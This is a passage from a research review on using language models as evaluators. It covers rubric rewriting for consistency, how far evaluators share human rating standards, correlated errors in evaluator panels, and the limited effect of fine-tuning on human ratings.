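In the example, s is 0.6, so rewriting helps on average only if the editor is right more than 60 per cent of the time. Agreement among the evaluators rises whichever reading the editor chooses. Without human ratings, the editor has only the guideline and the evaluators' reasons to work from, and Han and Kim attribute the SummEval result to this. They also cite geometric work on how evaluators can share a standard that human raters don't use.

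Averaging may add to the problem. When a panel splits over a summary, its average score falls in the middle, which is a reasonable guess if the right reading is uncertain or the experts themselves were divided. After the rewrite, the panel agrees on one reading, so averaging no longer protects against large errors.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how meaning can change when a model rewrites rules for consistency. One model applied rules for chatbot behaviour under 12 strategies of legal interpretation, such as reading the words narrowly or following their purpose. A second model then reworded five rules to reduce disagreement among the 12 readings. The measure of disagreement was entropy, which is 0 when all the readings give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts.

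Entropy fell to nearly zero on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting. But when seven people compared the rules produced by repeated prompting with the originals, a majority found the meaning substantially unchanged for only one of the five rules. Training the rewriting model with a penalty for large edits kept the meaning closer to the original.

Even rewrites that passed this check could change what a rule required. One original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new version only forbade promoting or condoning it. Most of the annotators accepted the change, but a neutral historical description of torture would arguably break the original rule and satisfy the new one. The new wording is easier to apply consistently partly because it requires less.

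Han and Kim suggest using disagreement within the panel to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human ratings or the annotators' original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean, but they did not test this. It would need far fewer ratings than a search over whole rubrics, since people would judge only the texts on which the panel disagrees about a criterion.

### What the null results leave open

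The SummEval result rules out a large gain in human agreement but not a small one. Ignoring ties, a rise of 0.02 in tau means that the panel orders one more pair of summaries in every hundred as the experts do, so the interval runs from about two pairs fewer to one pair more. AutoCalibrate's gain of 0.031 on the same dataset would fall just outside this interval, but AutoCalibrate started from a prompt with no criteria. To show that rewriting makes no practical difference, Han and Kim would have had to define the smallest difference that matters and show that the whole interval lies within that difference of zero. They acknowledge that they did not run this equivalence test.

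HealthBench was a weak test of the procedure. The editor rewrote only five of its 34 criteria, and these applied to 15 per cent of the test items. To raise alpha by 0.05 overall, the new wording would have needed to raise it by about 0.33 on those items. None of the five received examples. On USR, the evaluators already agreed well on several qualities, which left less to improve.

A single model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote each criterion only once. Another editor might choose readings closer to people's. Three of the five evaluators are also Claude models, which might interpret a Claude editor's wording the same way. That can't fully explain the higher agreement on SummEval, because average weighted kappa also rose from 0.578 to 0.654 among three small evaluators from different companies.

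The evaluators ran at or near their lowest reasoning settings. With more reasoning, they might work out an unclear criterion from context, so rewriting would help less, or they might apply the new wording more accurately. Some evaluators also gave inconsistent scores across repeated runs. On SummEval, GPT-6 Luna's score changed in 25 per cent of comparisons between runs with the original rubric and 21 per cent with the rewritten one. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 9 and 11 per cent.

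Combining five evaluators removes much of this instability before the comparison with human judgements. If clearer wording mainly makes individual evaluators more consistent, it would improve the combined score only slightly, and a developer who uses only one evaluator might benefit more.

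## A geometric test of whether evaluators share the human standard

When Han and Kim rewrote disputed criteria, their evaluators agreed more with one another but no more with the experts. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, looked for the same pattern in evaluators whose criteria had not been rewritten. They studied how 42 evaluators (15 ordinary models and 27 modified versions of three of them) judged answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages.

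Three people each rated the 1,182 answers in the main comparison on three criteria. Task quality is whether the answer meets constraints that a rater can check, linguistic acceptability is whether a native speaker would find it grammatical and natural, and hallucination is whether it contains unsupported content. Five evaluators scored the same answers: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Forty evaluators, including four of these five, scored a separate set of 405 health answers, each of which has only one merged human score per criterion.

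### Scores as directions

A rater's scores for n texts form a list of n numbers, which one can treat as an arrow (a vector) in n-dimensional space. After subtracting each rater's average, the length of the arrow shows how widely the rater spreads the scores, and its direction shows which texts the rater puts above or below average, and by how much relative to the others. The angle between two arrows depends only on the correlation r between the two sets of scores:

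θ = arccos |r|

Three texts are enough to show the difference between spread and direction.

| Rater | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Spread relative to the person | Angle to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0° |
| Evaluator A | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0° |
| Evaluator B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 60° |

Score mapping could correct evaluator A, which agrees with the person about the texts but uses half the person's score range, but it could not correct evaluator B, which uses the full range and disagrees with the person about which text is best.

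The five evaluators' ratings of task quality were on average 60.7 degrees from the human ratings. This angle corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, which leaves 76 per cent of the variance unexplained (1 − 0.49²). People agreed with each other only slightly more. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared one person's ratings with the average of the other two, the angle was 56.4 degrees, which leaves 69 per cent unexplained.

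### Why both sides need the same two-person average

An average of several people is an easier target than a single person, and one can calculate by how much. If human raters correlate with one another at h, averaging k of them multiplies an outsider's correlation by

√(k / (1 + (k − 1)h))

On task quality, the correlation between two people (h) was 0.474, and the correlation between an evaluator and a single person was 0.418. When the evaluator is compared with the average of all three people, the formula gives 0.519, which is what the study measured. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would wrongly suggest that evaluators agree with people more than people agree with each other.

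The remedy is to hold out one person, average the other two, and compare both the evaluator and the held-out person with that average. Both correlations then rise by the same factor, to about 0.49 for evaluators and 0.55 for people, so the evaluators' correlation is still 88 per cent of the human one. For a single criterion, the angle adds no information to a properly matched correlation.

### The three agreements

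The study's most useful result is a comparison of three correlations, each between two individual raters.

| Criterion | Evaluators with one another | People with one another | Evaluators with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability, evaluators agree with one another as much as people do, but they agree with people much less. From the first column alone, the evaluators would seem as good as a human panel.

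One can estimate from these figures how similar the two standards are. If evaluators and people were measuring the same quality, each with independent errors, the third correlation should be the square root of the product of the first two. For linguistic acceptability that is 0.357, but the actual correlation is 0.207. Under the usual correction for noise, the actual correlation divided by the expected one estimates the correlation between the standard that the evaluators share and the one that people share. This ratio is 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality, so the two standards differ even on task quality, though much less.

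Mukherjee and colleagues explain the contrast by calling task quality objective and the other two criteria subjective. But task quality is their only example of an objective criterion, and whether an answer contains unsupported content is arguably a factual question too.

They also propose a way to predict, from human ratings alone, which criteria will cause trouble. They compute the number of independent dimensions in the three people's scores, which came to about 2.1 for task quality and 2.4 for the others. This is less informative than it sounds. For three raters with equal spreads and equal correlations h, the statistic reduces to

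3 / (1 + 2h²)

With h at 0.474 this gives 2.07, and with h at 0.36 it gives 2.38. The "dimensionality" is therefore almost entirely a measure of how well people agree, and in the study's own controls it predicts nothing once human agreement is taken into account. The remaining practical advice is to be more careful with an evaluator where people agree less.

### Noise, language and narrow scales

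Random noise in the human ratings can't explain the 0.58, because it also lowers the correlation between people, and the correction above allows for that.

Noise is harder to rule out on the health answers. Evaluators correlated at 0.180 with one another and 0.093 with the human scores, but without separate human ratings, there is no way to measure how well people agreed. If two people's ratings would have correlated at only 0.05, noise alone could explain the low correlation with the human scores. Agreement that poor seems unlikely given the results on the other answers, but it remains possible.

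The evaluators may also be weak in these languages. Judging whether a sentence sounds natural in Odia takes a better command of the language than checking whether an answer lists the documents needed to open a bank account, so weak language skills could produce the same pattern across criteria. The gap between the evaluators' agreement with one another and their agreement with people also varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. Against this explanation, two models built for Indian languages correlated less with people on the health answers (0.083) than a group of four large general models that included GPT-5.5 (0.131). But the Indian-language models are small, so they may know the languages well and still be poor evaluators. The study has no English condition to settle the question.

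A narrow scale is the least convincing explanation. The evaluators agreed with people best on task quality, even though they used 69 per cent of the human spread there, less than on the other two criteria. Mukherjee and colleagues also converted each evaluator's scores to the human distribution, which changed the angles on these answers by at most 0.13 degrees. However, this conversion can't separate answers that an evaluator scored the same.

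Studies of peer review show how easily spread can be confused with direction. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared LLM reviews of 504 conference papers with human ones, measuring both the model and a held-out reviewer against the average of the other reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to that average than the held-out reviewer did (0.882 against 0.835, where 1 is a perfect match). But the study measured distance between scores, and a reviewer who gives every paper a middling score is seldom far from the average. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that models do use a narrower part of the scale than people on papers from the same conference. It also found that none of the three models it tested reproduced the human distinction between papers accepted as posters and those chosen for talks.

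*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, makes the opposite error. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro correlated with people better than people did with each other, but dismisses this as an artefact of scores that were too spread out, because the evaluator overrated the best models and underrated the worst. Stretching all the scores evenly can't raise a correlation, so the evaluator must also have separated the models more consistently than individual people did. That is an advantage for ranking them, even if the scores exaggerate the differences.

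### What averaging evaluators can do

Averaging evaluators reduces the effect of their independent mistakes but not their shared ones. The table gives the angle to the same two-person average, and smaller is better. The last column is calculated from the averaging formula because only three people rated each answer.

| Criterion | One evaluator | Five evaluators | One person | Five people (calculated) |
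|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 51.2° | 56.4° | 43° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 67.6° | 64.4° | 52° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 65.5° | 63.8° | 51° |

Averaging evaluators helped on every criterion. Averaging two was enough to beat one person on task quality, but averaging five was not enough on the other two criteria.

Mukherjee and colleagues go further and conclude that no number of such evaluators would match a single person on those two criteria. They assume that each added evaluator brings about 60 per cent of the previous one's improvement, which puts the limits at 66.5 and 64.6 degrees. But improvements from averaging shrink more slowly, and the averaging formula gives limits of about 65 degrees for linguistic acceptability, almost level with one person, and 61 degrees for hallucinations, clearly better than one person.

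The broader point still holds, because a large panel should be compared with a large group of people. By the same formula, an unlimited number of people would reach about 43 or 44 degrees on both criteria. Averaging more evaluators can't close the remaining gap of about 20 degrees, because their shared standard differs from the human one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar limit in English. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and an evaluator was wrong if it differed from their majority. The evaluators' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, so the nine votes were worth

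9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent ones. However many similar models one added, the figure could not pass 1/0.391, or about 2.6. People scored 5.8 on the same measure. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case, and in half of those cases they saw a contradiction that most people didn't. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 71.8. On a second set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points.

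Stronger models don't obviously make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the labelled answer in an average of 92 per cent of 400 pairs. But the three models' errors correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their majority vote was less accurate (68 per cent) than the three were individually, on average (71 per cent).

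But wrong labels could explain much of the 0.56. Suppose 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, and each evaluator independently misjudges 3 per cent of the pairs. The evaluators will then match 92 per cent of the labels, and their apparent errors will correlate at 0.59, because they will usually all disagree with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of added label noise only on the weaker models, which make so many mistakes of their own that the noise hardly matters.

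Their most practical result is that weak and strong models rarely made the same mistakes. Adding the five small models to six frontier ones raised the majority vote's accuracy on the safety pairs from 67.3 to 71.3 per cent. But on the first set, the three strongest models did better without the small ones.

### Rated examples and training

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried to bring evaluators closer to people by putting human-rated examples in the prompt and by training the models on human judgements. They tested these methods only on the health answers, using the open models Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse. They tested the two methods that combined training with rated examples only on Sarvam-M.

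| Version | Model families | Spread relative to people | Angle | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3 | 0.32 | 87.7° | 0.081 |
| Rated examples in the prompt | 3 | 0.62 | 88.3° | 0.122 |
| Fine-tuned on human ratings | 3 | 1.07 | 87.1° | 0.129 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained on preferences | 3 | 1.08 | 87.1° | 0.132 |
| Trained with rated examples in each prompt | 1 | 0.65 | 88.0° | 0.177 |
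| Trained on preferences, rated examples in the prompt | 1 | 0.63 | 88.1° | 0.184 |

Fine-tuning more than tripled the spread of the scores, to slightly more than the human spread, but hardly changed the angle. The researchers conclude that training makes an evaluator use more of the scale without teaching it what people value.

The table partly contradicts this, because the correlations rose. The angle column doesn't match the correlation column because each angle covers all four health criteria together and measures the worst-matched direction among them, which is close to 90 degrees for almost anyone. Unrelated scores would give 88.8 degrees, and even held-out people were at 74 to 78 on the daily-life answers. If the correlations are converted to angles by taking their arccosines instead, the rise from 0.081 to 0.132 is a turn of about three degrees towards the human scores. The combined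 angle is not sensitive enough to detect a change that small.

The researchers also found that at most 3.5 per cent of the squared length of each change in the scores was in the direction of the human ratings. With 405 answers, a change in a random direction would have only about 0.25 per cent in that direction. Training therefore moved the scores towards the human ratings more than chance would, but most of the change was unrelated to them.

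Fine-tuning made some results worse. It widened the spread of the accuracy scores to more than twice the human spread, and the correlation for completeness fell from 0.134 to 0.079.

The last two rows look best, but Sarvam-M started at 0.106, above the three-model average, and rated examples in the prompt alone raised it to 0.184. Training did not raise that overall figure further, although only the versions in the last two rows improved on all four criteria. Such prompts also raised Gemma from 0.124 to 0.166 but barely helped Aya (0.011 to 0.019). The researchers chose the best version of each model by its correlation on the test answers, so luck may explain part of these gains. Score mapping fitted to as many as 160 human-rated answers did not match the best result.

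### English texts and newer models

No study has repeated the whole design in English, but several report some of the same agreements. The closest is *M-GATE*, where three evaluators and three people rated English sentences that a model had translated into another language and back. Evaluators correlated at 0.83 with one another, people at 0.71, and evaluators with people at about 0.65. After the noise correction, the correlation between the two standards is 0.85, almost the same as for task quality in the Indian languages. Whether a sentence has kept its meaning is also fairly easy to check. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where the task was to judge whether a reply broke a particular rule, kappa was 0.71 between an evaluator and people, and 0.76 between people.

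Evaluators appear to do worse on more open-ended judgements, though not always for the reasons the papers give. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three senior law students and three recent models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rate GPT-5.4's analyses of human rights cases. Agreement (alpha) on how thorough each step of the analysis was reached 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. The models' correlations with the students' average ranged from 0.16 to 0.33, and the paper concludes that the models are consistent but not valid.

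The students agreed so little that their average is a very noisy target. If alpha reflects that noise fairly well, we would expect a model that shared the students' standard perfectly, and was as consistent as these three, to reach only about 0.31. The three models averaged 0.24. Most of the students' ratings were 4s and 5s, which left few differences to agree about, so this result is weak evidence that the models apply a different standard.

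*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports a similar but smaller gap, with models correlating at 0.34 with one another and at 0.22 with the reviewers' average scores.

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, suggest that evaluators may agree because they all reward formatting, fluency and a confident tone. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored writing by 32 models on 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. In one task, the evaluators gave a pitch for a Chinese tutoring company more than 9 out of 10, although China had banned that kind of business in 2021. The researchers then had each evaluator set out what it knew about the subject and what might bias it, write its own criteria, and score again. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT's was 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

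This procedure lowered the correlation between evaluators by 21 to 34 per cent across the texts by two of the models. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the earlier agreement was superficial, but evaluators that write their own criteria may disagree simply because they are scoring different things. A further test supports this second, simpler explanation.

| What the evaluators shared | Correlation, DeepSeek-R1's texts | Correlation, Qwen3-235B's texts |
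|---|---|---|
| Nothing, each wrote its own criteria | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Five criterion names, such as "style" | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A full rubric written by Claude | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Original checklist, no added knowledge | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Giving the evaluators the same five headings restored most of the agreement on one model's texts and all of it on the other's, even though the evaluators still drew on their own knowledge. Much of the agreement between evaluators evidently comes from sharing headings. That doesn't make it superficial, since people also need to know what they are rating. The study has no human ratings, and the researchers didn't vary formatting or tone while keeping the content fixed, so shared surface cues remain a plausible explanation they didn't test.

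Evaluators can also agree because they all follow the majority of people. The Thai bar-exam study, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, extended its panel to 26 models. On the three answers that had split the examiners, two examiners gave scores of 6 to 8 and the third gave 1 or 2. Twenty-two of the models averaged between 5 and 8, and none consistently scored as the third examiner did. The models shared the more popular of two human standards that the regulations allowed. A developer who picks the evaluator that best matches average human scores will tend to select for the majority view, and the agreement figures won't show that some people held a different one.
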